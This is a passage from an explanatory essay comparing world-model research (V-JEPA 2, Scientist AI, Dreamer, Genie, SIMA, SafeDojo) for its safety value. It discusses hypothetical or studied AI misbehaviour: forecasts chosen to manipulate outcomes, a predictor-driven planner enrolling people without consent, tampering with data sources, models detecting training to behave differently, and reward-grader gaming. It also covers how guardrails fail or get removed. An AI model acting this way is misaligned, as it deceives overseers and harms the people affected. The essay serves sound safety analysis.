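The V-JEPA 2 experiments therefore tested prediction and task success, not whether guardrails work. They do suggest that prediction errors could make guardrails fail. In one test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres to the side, but the planner's cost function was lowest at about 5 centimetres. A guardrail that has to keep the gripper 3 centimetres from a person's hand couldn't rely on predictions that far off.

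A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could put obstacles on the table, add a cost for touching them, and count how often the robot touches one anyway. They could also compare the predicted guardrail cost with the actual one, and check whether collisions become more common as the planner searches through more candidates. They would need far more than 20 runs of each task, because collisions may be rare. The shields that other researchers have added to DreamerV2 show that a safety mechanism based on a learned world model can be tested.

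More recent work has focused on the models themselves. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 proved a result about the target of JEPA training but showed that current models are still brittle. Brittleness is a problem for planning and a more serious one for guardrails, because a small change in the scene could make a dangerous state look harmless.

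### A billion dollars for world models

AMI Labs is based in Paris, with LeCun as executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun as chief executive. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03bn, more than ten times the whole budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The newsletter article *Right Once Drift Wrong* (2026) calls this the largest seed round in European history and puts the company's value before the investment at $3.5bn. The new investors therefore got about 23% of the company. Cathay Innovation and Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Bezos Expeditions, were among the lead investors, and the chip maker Nvidia also took part.

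The company's name comes from LeCun's time at Meta, where he used "advanced machine intelligence" for what others call artificial general intelligence. In the Paris talk, he said such a system needs a world model learned from sensory input, a consistent memory, the ability to plan, and safety by design. The first three would make an agent more capable whether or not it is safe.

At the RAISE conference in July 2026, LeCun explained why he left Meta. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and wants AMI to build world models instead. His view is hard to reconcile with how quickly language models have learned to write simulations and prove facts about software, but they may still be a poor basis for robots. In an interview in *Dædalus* (Manyika and LeCun, 2026), he explains his long focus on video by saying that "if we can do video,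 we can do everything". He also hopes for predictive models of cells and other systems too complex for one person to understand.

Investors have little besides the research by which to judge AMI. *Right Once Drift Wrong* describes the company as a scientific bet without a mature product. AMI has said little about what it plans to sell, and in September 2026 TechCrunch ran an article headlined "World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets".

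Secrecy may slow the spread of AMI's methods to other agent builders. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether AMI's agents have working guardrails. Meta, by contrast, published the code for V-JEPA 2, so anyone with a robot arm and some video can build on it.

### Is it a safety programme?

LeCun's supporters can argue that the world model has to come first, because testing a guardrail is pointless when the predictions it relies on are mostly wrong. A programme that took safety very seriously might therefore also have spent its first few years on video. They can also argue that, if powerful agents are coming anyway, explicit objectives that people can inspect are better than values spread across billions of parameters. An agent of this type also keeps its world model separate from the part that judges outcomes, a structure that fine-tuning cannot give a language model. Even Byrnes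 finds this separation useful, because researchers then know where each part is and how it changes.

But almost all the work has gone into capability. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that more than half the body of the 2022 paper is about designing and training the world model, while only a few paragraphs give specifics about the intrinsic cost. V-JEPA 2 is a trained black box, which puts it near the bottom of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for guaranteed safe AI. It has no verifier, and its planner works without guardrails. A robotics company could use all of it today and ignore the safety argument.

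Based on this record, LeCun's programme is mainly capabilities research, and controllability is a promising property of the design that his team has yet to demonstrate. AMI may have done more in private. If so, it has a strong commercial reason to publish the results, since buyers of home or hospital robots will want to know how the robots behave when a child is nearby but out of view.

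## Scientist AI: a world model meant not to act

Unlike LeCun, who would build a safe agent around a world model, Yoshua Bengio would build the world model without an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, which explains data and estimates how likely things are but has no goals of its own. Four months later, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

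The system has three proposed uses. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and choose experiments. Companies could use it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the predicted chance of harm is too high. Researchers could also ask it whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and how, since an agent might have its own reasons to give a misleading answer.

### Many theories, one probability

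Scientist AI has two parts. The world model generates theories that could explain the data, and the inference machine uses them to answer questions with a probability. In standard notation, the weight of a theory $\theta$ after seeing data $D$ is

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\, 2^{-\ell(\theta)},$$

where $P(D \mid \theta)$ measures how well the theory predicts the data and $\ell(\theta)$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves a theory's weight. To find the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$, the inference machine averages over the theories:

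$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{\theta} P(Y \mid X, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid D).$$

Suppose fish are dying in a river, and two theories fit the measurements equally well. The first is that warm water is killing them, and the second is that a solvent from a factory is. The second theory takes one more bit to write down, so it gets a weight of one third and the first gets two thirds. An agent running the factory proposes to release more solvent. Under the first theory this does no harm, and under the second there is a 90% chance that more fish will die. The weighted average is 30%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% blocks the release. Ordinary training might have settled on the warm-water theory alone, since it fits the data just as well, and predicted no risk.

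The average also helps planners. Bengio and colleagues warn that software searching an overconfident model for good plans will find "false treasures", plans that look good only in the model. They see this as a weakness of model-based AI outside games and simulations, and fixing it would also benefit a company that trains agents inside learned models.

Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the sum, partly by training on examples that the world model generates. The paper compares this to Go. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network, and DeepMind's Go program became superhuman by training on games it generated from the rules. If the same approach works for science in general, an AI could learn from much less real-world data. The paper concedes that these methods have so far handled only specialised theories, short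 enough for networks much smaller than frontier models.

### What "non-agentic" means

The 2025 paper describes agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. The paper argues that the dangers it describes require all three, so removing one should be enough to prevent them. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it can output only probabilities, which limits its affordances, and its training should leave it without goals.

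A system is goal-directed, in the paper's sense, if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning. A program that estimates whether a photograph shows a cat has no preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it acquires one if the developers count mistakes about cats double. This narrow definition does not cover how much influence an answer has, and a forecast can have a great deal of influence.

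For example, if a trusted system gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money and the bank may fail. If the system gives a 5% chance, the bank may survive. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards, so a system rewarded for accuracy in the real world could learn to choose between them, or even to make the world more predictable.

Several choices in the design are meant to prevent this:

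- **A fixed dataset.** Training compares the system's answers only with data that the answers can't change. No forecast earns anything by causing a bank run.
- **Claims kept apart from facts.** The data says that a newspaper called the bank sound on a certain date, and the system has to infer whether the bank was sound. People's goals and lies then become evidence to explain, whereas a language model learns to imitate them.
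- **No memory between questions.** The same question gets the same answer each time, so the system can't carry a plan from one question to the next.
- **One correct answer.** The training objective has a single best solution for each consistent question. A contradictory question would allow any answer, and so leave room for a hidden agenda, which is why the guardrail should reject it.

Publishing the system's forecast about the bank could still cause a run. The paper therefore suggests asking the system how likely the bank is to fail if nobody ever sees the answer. A second copy of the system can then estimate whether publishing that answer would do harm.

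*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into a formal safety argument. It calls the question-answering part the Predictor, and describes the training as consequence-invariant because it never selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so.

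The risk depends heavily on whether errors are coordinated. Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular answers to be wrong, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The chance of all 20 being wrong is $10^{-20}$ if the errors are independent, but 10% if one gap in the data causes them all. Consequence-invariant training removes one strong reason for errors to coincide, but it can't fill gaps in the data. The 2026 paper measures safety against what a reasoner could conclude from the available data, which may not reveal every hazard.

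The step that separates claims from facts is also unfinished. The 2026 paper lists its requirements but doesn't provide an algorithm. Sorting most of the world's text this way would probably require a language model, which could introduce some of the biases the step is supposed to remove.

### Turning a predictor into a planner

Even a Predictor with no goals can serve somebody else's. Suppose a publisher wants its newsletter to have 10,000 subscribers by the end of the year. A short program can pursue that goal by repeating four steps:

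1. List some possible actions, perhaps with the help of a language model.
2. For each action, ask the Predictor how likely the newsletter is to reach 10,000 subscribers if the publisher takes it.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the action and its result to a record, and include the record in the next round of questions.

If $G$ is the goal, $h_t$ the record so far, $o_{t+1}$ the latest result and $Q$ the Predictor's answer, the program computes

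$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q(G \mid h_t, a), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

In the first round, the Predictor might give these answers:

| Action | Reaches 10,000 subscribers | Breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| Buy advertisements | 30% | 0.2% |
| Publish better articles | 35% | 0.1% |
| Sign people up without asking | 90% | 97% |

The program signs people up for newsletters without asking them, even though the Predictor answered every question honestly and has no goal involving newsletters. The program supplied the goal, the memory and the ability to act, and the Predictor supplied the intelligence, so together they have all three ingredients of agency. Giving the Predictor no memory doesn't prevent this, because the program includes the whole record in each question.

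This is the same model-based planning that the delivery robot does, but with questions in ordinary language instead of a table of routes. As with the robot, a guardrail can use the last column to block the worst action. If it blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of breaking the law, the program publishes better articles instead.

Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion and warn that a user could carry it out "intentionally or inadvertently". Their main safeguard is another copy of Scientist AI that checks each question and answer and withholds the answer if the estimated risk is too high. They want this copy to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, and to use extra computation on questions that look like attacks. They also stress that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties. One reason, which the newsletter example shows, is that anyone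 with a copy of the Predictor can delete the check.

Even if the guardrail stays in place, its limit has to be chosen well. In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing, and blocks the action when the logarithm of their ratio exceeds a limit. Raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten, while raising it from 50% to 60% multiplies them by 1.5. A limit set at a fivefold increase in the odds would therefore block the first action and allow the second, even though the first adds 0.9 percentage points of risk and the second adds 10. A designer would probably want to limit the added risk as well.

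The planner's search can also find dangerous plans that the guardrail wrongly approves, just as a robot's search can find a dangerous shortcut that its world model wrongly predicts is safe. The safety argument relies on training that doesn't select for dangerous errors, but the planner's search can select for them after training. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the Predictor.

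So if the training works, the separation holds for the Predictor itself, but developers can still use it to build a system as agentic as they like.

### Why tools tend to become agents

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that developers will have strong economic reasons to turn tool AIs into agents. A tool AI only gives information or advice and leaves the actions to people, which makes it slower and more expensive to use. If a task takes 200 steps and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals take 100 minutes of that person's time. A competitor whose agent doesn't wait for approval can do the same task for less money.

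Gwern's second argument is that agency makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to study, which calculation to run, which tool to use and when to stop will learn and reason better than one that only processes whatever it receives. If this is right, a tool AI would be less intelligent than an agent, as well as unable to act.

Scientist AI already makes some of these choices. In the 2026 version, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that might help answer a question, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. The 2025 plan also includes a network that proposes experiments based on how much they would reduce uncertainty between theories. Both are meant to make answers more accurate without favoring any particular answer. But experiments change the world, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that a system looking for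 informative results might tamper with its sources. It suggests framing the question in a way that rules out such tampering.

Bengio and colleagues mostly agree with Gwern about the economic pressure. They expect competition between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous systems, and they think only global coordination can stop it. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on rules if they can get many of AI's benefits without agents.

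The guardrail offers another answer to Gwern's first argument. If software can check the 200 steps in a few seconds, the agent can keep most of its speed without a person approving each step. This agent should be safer than one without a guardrail. The guardrail would also help companies sell agents for work that is currently too risky to hand over.

### From an agent back to its model

The newsletter program turns a model into an agent. Richens and colleagues instead start with a capable agent and prove that it must have learned a world model. Their proof assumes nothing about how developers built or trained the agent. It does require that the environment is finite and fully observed, that its rules never change, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the agent always has at least two actions. The agent must also make the same choice whenever it faces the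 same history and goal.

The proof recovers the model by offering the agent either-or goals and watching what it chooses. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 80% of the time, and we want to learn that figure from a robot's choices alone. In a simplified version of the method, the robot succeeds if it pulls the left lever and the door then opens more than $k$ times in 50 presses, or if it pulls the right lever and the door then opens at most $k$ times. A perfect robot pulls the left lever for every $k$ up to 39 and the right lever from 40 onwards, so we can infer the 80% from its switch at 40 out of 50.

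A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place, but longer goals leave less room for error. For an agent that achieves at least 96% of the best possible success rate, the theorem's bound gives these limits for an event with a true probability of 80%:

| Maximum number of sub-goals | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19 |
| 50 | 8 |
| 200 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2 |

The error roughly halves each time the goals get four times as long. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,000 sub-goals must contain an estimate within 6 percentage points of the truth. By contrast, a second theorem shows that an agent doesn't need a world model if it optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. No method can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even roughly.

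Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. Even so, the recovered model's average error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

None of this shows that a system with a world model is an agent or will become one, so the theorem doesn't count against Scientist AI. A weather simulator, for example, predicts storms but has no goals. The paper does point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, with no further data. The newsletter program relies on this, but somebody has to add the objective and the search.

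The theorem also suggests that, if capable agents already contain world models, safety researchers might extract them for guardrails that check the agents' plans. But such a model can be badly wrong about rare events, and it may not show what causes what. If a fire alarm and a sprinkler always go off together, an agent can plan well in that building without knowing which one triggers the other, but someone who wants to disconnect the alarm needs to know whether the sprinkler will still work. Scientist AI is supposed to generate causal theories that answer this kind of question, so its guardrail could catch dangers that a model extracted from the agent would miss.

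### LawZero's plans, money and results

LawZero started in June 2025 with US$30m. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that it had raised more than US$35m by late August. Besides the Gates Foundation, its backers include the Future of Life Institute, Skype's founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300m. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada. By comparison, AMI Labs raised more than three times as much in its first round.

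LawZero may need far more, because its guardrail has to keep up with the agents it checks. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that LawZero will begin with open-source models to demonstrate the method, then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for frontier-scale training. The plan becomes more dual-use as it succeeds. A Predictor that can guard the most capable agents would have to model the world about as well as they do, and a short program could then use it to plan.

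The published results are mostly theoretical. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution. The formal safety argument followed in the summer, along with proposals for experiments to test its assumptions. These experiments are important because the mathematics can't show that a large network trained this way will make good predictions or lack hidden goals.

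LawZero has also published an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals during one sentence and asked it which sentence it was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They also learned from examples to distinguish a disturbance that developers use in training from one that developers sometimes add when a model is in use. A model might therefore be able to recognise that it is in training and behave differently there. These results support LawZero's worry about hidden goals in ordinary models, but the experiment didn't test Scientist AI.

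The plan has moved closer to agents. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio described the aim as a non-agentic, trustworthy AI. The 2026 paper still keeps goals out of the Predictor but puts any agency the system needs into separate code, which people can audit and the Predictor can block. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), such code proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. In July 2026, LawZero said that agentic extensions were "precisely the directions of current research".

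This is only a partial reversal, because the 2025 paper had already suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails, might be a good starting point for building safer agents. But that idea came at the end of the paper, and it is now a main line of work. Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, calls safety and capability "deeply complementary". If he is right, companies will have a commercial reason to adopt the method, and some of them will want it mainly for their agents.

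LawZero has published its proposal and proofs, and to persuade AI companies it has to show them how the method works. It doesn't appear to have published a policy on which trained models or training methods it would withhold. The 2025 paper calls for security measures around the use of Scientist AI but gives no rules for releasing it, whereas ARIA wanted its machine-learning team to review every publication and licence. The proofs alone are of little use to someone building an agent, but the weights of a frontier-scale Predictor would provide most of a planner, and anyone who downloaded them could leave out the guardrail.

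## Agents trained inside learned world models

Danijar Hafner and colleagues build the Dreamer agents, which learn to act by practising inside a world model. Google DeepMind teams built Genie, which generates worlds to explore, and SIMA, an agent that plays video games. All of these projects aim to make agents more capable, and none started as AI safety research. They are therefore a useful comparison for LawZero and ARIA, because their results show how much a learned world model helps an agent when capability is the only goal.

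### How Dreamer practises

Suppose a Dreamer agent has to learn to chop down a tree in the video game Minecraft. It starts by playing badly and recording what it sees, what it does and what reward it earns. An encoder compresses each picture into a list of numbers called the latent state, and the world model learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. As *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, the third version of Dreamer also predicts the reward and whether the game continues, and it must be able to redraw the picture from the latent state.

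The agent then practises without playing. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, the policy picks another, and so on for a short stretch. A network called the critic estimates how much reward would follow. Leaving out a term for games that end, training aims at the total

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The setting $\lambda$ decides how far to trust the imagined rewards over the critic. If an action leads to a higher total than the critic expected, the policy becomes more likely to choose it. The agent then goes back to the game with a better policy, gathers new records and repeats the process.

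When DreamerV3's developers stopped either image reconstruction or reward prediction from shaping the latent state, they found that the agent relied mostly on reconstruction. Unlike MuZero's model, DreamerV3's therefore keeps much information that doesn't affect the reward, and a safety checker might need some of it. But the latent state is a list of unlabelled numbers, and Wang and colleagues warn that models of this type may compress information about a hazard or make it hard to audit.

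### Diamonds

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025 under a slightly different title) introduced DreamerV3, which worked on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. DreamerV3 was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human play or a planned series of training tasks. Finding a diamond requires making a series of tools first and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes.

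Every agent trained on Minecraft in the original DreamerV3 experiments found a diamond within 100 million steps. At the game's speed of 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of continuous play. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that even then the agent succeeds only occasionally.

A robot can't spend 58 days learning by trial and error, so Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set their next agent, Dreamer 4, the harder task of learning to find diamonds without playing the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, which included every key press and mouse movement. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and recognise when they had completed a task. Finally, it practised inside its own world model.

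The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 new hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning from recordings alone. OpenAI's VPT, which had learned from about 100 times as much video, mostly got no further than making sticks. Hafner and colleagues also trained Gemma 3, a model that handles language and images, to imitate the same players, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

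Dreamer 4's world model helped the agent with each task, but people worked out the order of the tasks leading to a diamond. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.997$, a reward 20 seconds away counts for 30% of its value, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing, so the team couldn't rely on the diamond alone to teach the agent every earlier step. They instead trained it on 20 shorter tasks and, in the test, gave it a fixed sequence of prompts leading towards the diamond.

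### A model that someone can play

Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model of Minecraft. When the player had placed only a few blocks of a wall, that earlier model often generated large structures that nobody had built. However, Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change into something else.

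The model needs few recordings of actions. When it was trained with key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours of the video, it still achieved 85% of the benefit of having them throughout, by one measure of picture accuracy, and the full benefit by another. It could also predict the effects of actions in two parts of the game where it had seen only video without recorded actions. Together with the V-JEPA 2 results, this answers much of the worry that a model can't learn what actions do from ordinary footage.

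Some of the design choices resemble ideas from safety research. In Dreamer 4, the part of the network that receives the current task can use the model's predictions, but the predictions can't depend on the task. Otherwise the model might learn from successful players that wanting a diamond makes one more likely to appear. The team also trained the policy on clips in which players succeed, but trained the predictions on an ordinary sample of the recordings, because a model trained on too many successes predicts success too often.

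Bengio's Predictor is also supposed to give answers that don't depend on what anybody wants. Hafner and colleagues wanted this for a different reason, because an agent that practises in an overly optimistic model learns plans that fail in the game. Agent builders will therefore fix some kinds of over-optimistic predictions without encouragement from safety researchers. They have less reason to measure how often the model fails to predict a rare accident, and the Minecraft tests don't include anything like that.

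### Genie builds the world and SIMA plays in it

While Dreamer learns a model of one game or one set of recordings, Genie 3 produces a new world from a text prompt. In *Genie 3*, Ball and Spencer (2025) describe it as the first general-purpose world model that people can explore in real time, at 24 frames a second, with scenes that stay consistent for minutes. According to Hafner and colleagues, its controls are limited to moving the camera and pressing one generic "interact" button, so Genie 3 couldn't be given Dreamer 4's Minecraft test.

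SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, used Genie 3 as a training ground. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent based on Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models, which sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse as a person would. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing in ten games and research environments. The team then let it improve on its own:

1. A Gemini model looks at the scene and proposes a task, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop.
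2. SIMA 2 attempts the task inside the world that Genie 3 generates.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts and tries again.

SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, where its scores rose on nearly all tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural scenes, such as walking up to a red mushroom, although it hadn't practised there. The skills carried over to different surroundings, but both sets of tasks mostly involved finding the way to something.

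Gemini's scores served as both the reward and the measure of success. If Gemini gives high scores to videos that only look successful, training will teach SIMA 2 to produce such videos, and the reported scores will rise even if the agent doesn't get better at the tasks. The SIMA team had adjusted the scoring to match people's preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this risk. A separate experiment provides better evidence that the training loop works. In *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 hadn't seen before, the agent trained on its own attempts and then built a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 couldn't do. But *ASKA* is an ordinary video game, so that experiment didn't test training inside a learned world model.

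The team says it worked with Google DeepMind's responsible development staff, particularly because the agent can improve itself. The team gave early access only to a small group of academics and game developers.

### Newer systems in games, robotics and driving

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the successor to Genie 3 on 27 October. The new model has sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists the training of agents like SIMA as a possible use and calls realistic simulation a stepping stone towards artificial general intelligence. In one robotics example, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while Genie 4 renders the scene.

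This kind of simulation could mislead a safety checker. Given the caption "the robot picks up the glass", a system built to follow captions may show that happening even if the real robot would drop the glass. A checker needs a prediction of what the robot's movements would do, regardless of the plan. Genie 4 also supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, and Google DeepMind lists interactions between several agents as an unsolved problem. The safety measures Google DeepMind describes address harmful content and watermarking, and don't test whether a simulated success would also happen in a real kitchen.

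The encyclopaedia article *Genie (world model)* reports that the robotaxi company Waymo adopted a fine-tuned version of Genie 3 in February 2026 to simulate unusual situations for training its cars. A checker's needs usually differ most from a planner's in modelling rare events, but a company whose cars carry passengers has a commercial reason to model them too. This makes driving one of the better places to look for useful safety work by industry. To estimate crash risk, the simulator would still need to produce events at realistic frequencies, since a video of a possible accident doesn't show how likely it is.

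Robotics researchers have started to combine the world model and the policy in one network. *WAM-RL* (2026) describes several of these "world-action models", which generate a video of the future together with the actions that lead to it. One of them, DreamZero, handled unfamiliar tasks and different robot bodies much better than models that predict only actions. *WAM-RL* extends this approach by improving both the actions and the predictions while the robot learns.

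Combining prediction and the choice of action in one network is good for performance but may make it harder to check the robot's actions. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and shared representations can make both parts fail together. If the network mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, it will steer the robot into the door and also predict that the robot gets through. A separate world model might predict the collision. LeCun's architecture and guaranteed safe AI both keep prediction separate from the choice of action, so if robot builders continue to merge the two, their models will become less useful for safety even as the robots improve.

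### What language-model agents owe to world models

The strongest general agents of late 2026 are language models that use tools, write code and operate computers. Explicit world models seem to have contributed much less to these agents than to robots.

SIMA 2 combines a language model with Genie 3, one of the best world models available at the time. Before any training on games, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks in SIMA 2's ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Most of the improvement over these baselines came from training on recordings of people playing. Training in Genie 3 came later, and the team calls it a preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model. The language model supplied the agent's general knowledge, proposed its tasks and judged its attempts.

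Learning to play also lowered SIMA 2's scores on other tasks, by about 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test relative to the original Gemini model. A company that mainly sells a research or coding assistant would want a good reason to accept this drop.

Predicting the results of actions still helps such agents, but the language model can do it without a separate simulator. Some developers train language models to predict what code or computer actions will do, as Meta did with its Code World Model. Others use language models to build world models. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) compares such methods with DreamerV3, and gives DreamerV3 the same demonstrations for a fairer comparison.

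If capable agents learn a world model anyway, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests, developers of language-model agents have little need for Dreamer. The need is greater in games and robotics, where agents need accurate predictions of movement many times a second. In Minecraft, Dreamer 4 beat the imitation agent built on Gemma 3. Hafner and colleagues also found that a network trained to predict Minecraft video was a better starting point than Gemma 3 even for pure imitation.

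AI companies publish little about how they train their best agents, and some may use learned simulators more than outsiders know. But judging by what they have published, progress on explicit world models would mainly speed up the development of robots, self-driving cars and game-playing agents.

### Adding safety to a Dreamer

*SafeDreamer* (2023) applies this work to safety by adding a second critic to Dreamer. The original critic estimates future reward, the new one estimates future penalties for unsafe events such as collisions, and training inside the world model uses both estimates. The agent can also use a planner that weighs safety and reward before each action. It must act in the environment to learn which events are penalized, which is acceptable in a simulator but more dangerous on a road.

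*VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a self-driving policy using a fixed set of recorded drives. Its world model, DreamerV3, simulates further drives with a safety estimate at each step, and the policy trains on these.

The most informative results come from *SafeDojo* (2026), which uses the same idea as Dreamer with a much larger model. *SafeDojo* fine-tuned Wan 2.2, a video generator, to predict what a robot arm's movements would do. For each group of four tasks, it used 1,500 simulated recordings, half of which contained collisions. One network learned to judge whether the imagined arm had succeeded, and another to predict the chance that it would touch an obstacle. The arm's policy then practised in the imagined videos, so it could make mistakes without breaking anything.

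For each situation, the policy tries 16 imagined runs, and training compares them with one another. Let $A^r$ be how far a run's task score is above the group's average, in standard deviations, and $A^c$ the same for its collision score. Training then encourages or discourages the run according to

$$A = A^r - \eta A^c, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \eta + 0.05\,(\bar{c} - 0.2)\big),$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the group's average collision score. If $\eta$ is 0.2, a run that is one standard deviation better at the task and two standard deviations riskier gets $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, so the policy learns to do more of the same. If $\eta$ is 0.6, it gets $-0.2$ and the policy learns to avoid it. The weight rises automatically while the average collision score is over the budget of 0.2. In LeCun's design, by contrast, the designer has to choose a fixed weight for each guardrail.

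The budget is much looser than it looks, because a run's collision score is the average predicted chance of contact over its 16 riskiest steps. If the model predicts certain contact at one step and none at the others, the score is $1/16$, or about 0.06, which is well within the limit. The researchers say that meeting the budget in imagination doesn't establish that the robot meets a safety constraint in use. The budget is a training method and shouldn't be treated as a gatekeeper's limit.

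They tested the arm in simulation with obstacles near the object it had to handle. All the methods began with the same policy, which had learned from collision-free demonstrations. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision | Share of completions with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| AEGIS: filters unsafe movements | 32.4% | 28.5% | 12% |
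| SafeVLA: safety training, no world model | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% |
| WMPO: world model, no safety training | 60.6% | 44.9% | 26% |
| SafeDojo: both | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |

SafeDojo completed the most tasks safely, but the last column shows that its successes were no cleaner than SafeVLA's. Its lead of about 8 percentage points over SafeVLA came from completing more tasks. In this test, then, the world model seems to have contributed mainly competence, while the safety training reduced the share of successes that involved a collision. (The methods differ in other ways too, and the table leaves out collisions in runs that failed.)

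The filter shows the opposite trade-off, much like the verifier in *The Verifier Tax*. AEGIS had the cleanest successes and the fewest of them.

SafeDojo is a small example of safety training that appears to have made an agent more capable. It completed more tasks than WMPO, and in a test on a single task, replacing the constrained training with an unconstrained version reduced completions from 60% to 40%. The researchers explain that an arm that hits an obstacle often gets stuck, loses its grip or knocks the target away. Safety training probably wouldn't improve performance where the dangerous shortcut works, such as when a delivery robot can bump into a pedestrian and still arrive on time. Even with SafeDojo, keeping $\eta$ fixed instead of letting it adjust raised completions to 68% while safe completions fell slightly, from 48% to 46%.

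These figures have several limitations. When the researchers moved the obstacles to places that hadn't appeared in training, SafeDojo and SafeVLA performed almost equally, with 49.6% and 49.5% safe completions. The results also depended heavily on the starting value of $\eta$. On one task, safe completions were 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. The researchers used 0.2, the best of these, and the task was part of the benchmark, so some of SafeDojo's lead may come from tuning. On a real arm, SafeDojo completed 76% of tasks, and 70% without a collision, but the researchers note that they ran only a modest number of trials.

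### Who has borrowed from whom

Agent research has helped this kind of safety research. *VLM-SAFE* uses DreamerV3, *SafeDojo* uses a commercial-scale video generator and a standard method for training language models, and earlier researchers added shields to DreamerV2. In each case, the researchers took a working model and added a cost function, a critic or a filter.

Evidence that this research borrowed from the safety proposals is much harder to find. *SIMA 2* discusses earlier research on games, world models, language-model agents and open-ended learning, but not guaranteed safe AI or Scientist AI. Hafner and colleagues credit the main techniques behind Dreamer 4's predictions to work on generating images and video. Even *SafeDojo* traces its approach to constrained reinforcement learning, citing a 1999 textbook, and to agents such as SafeDreamer.

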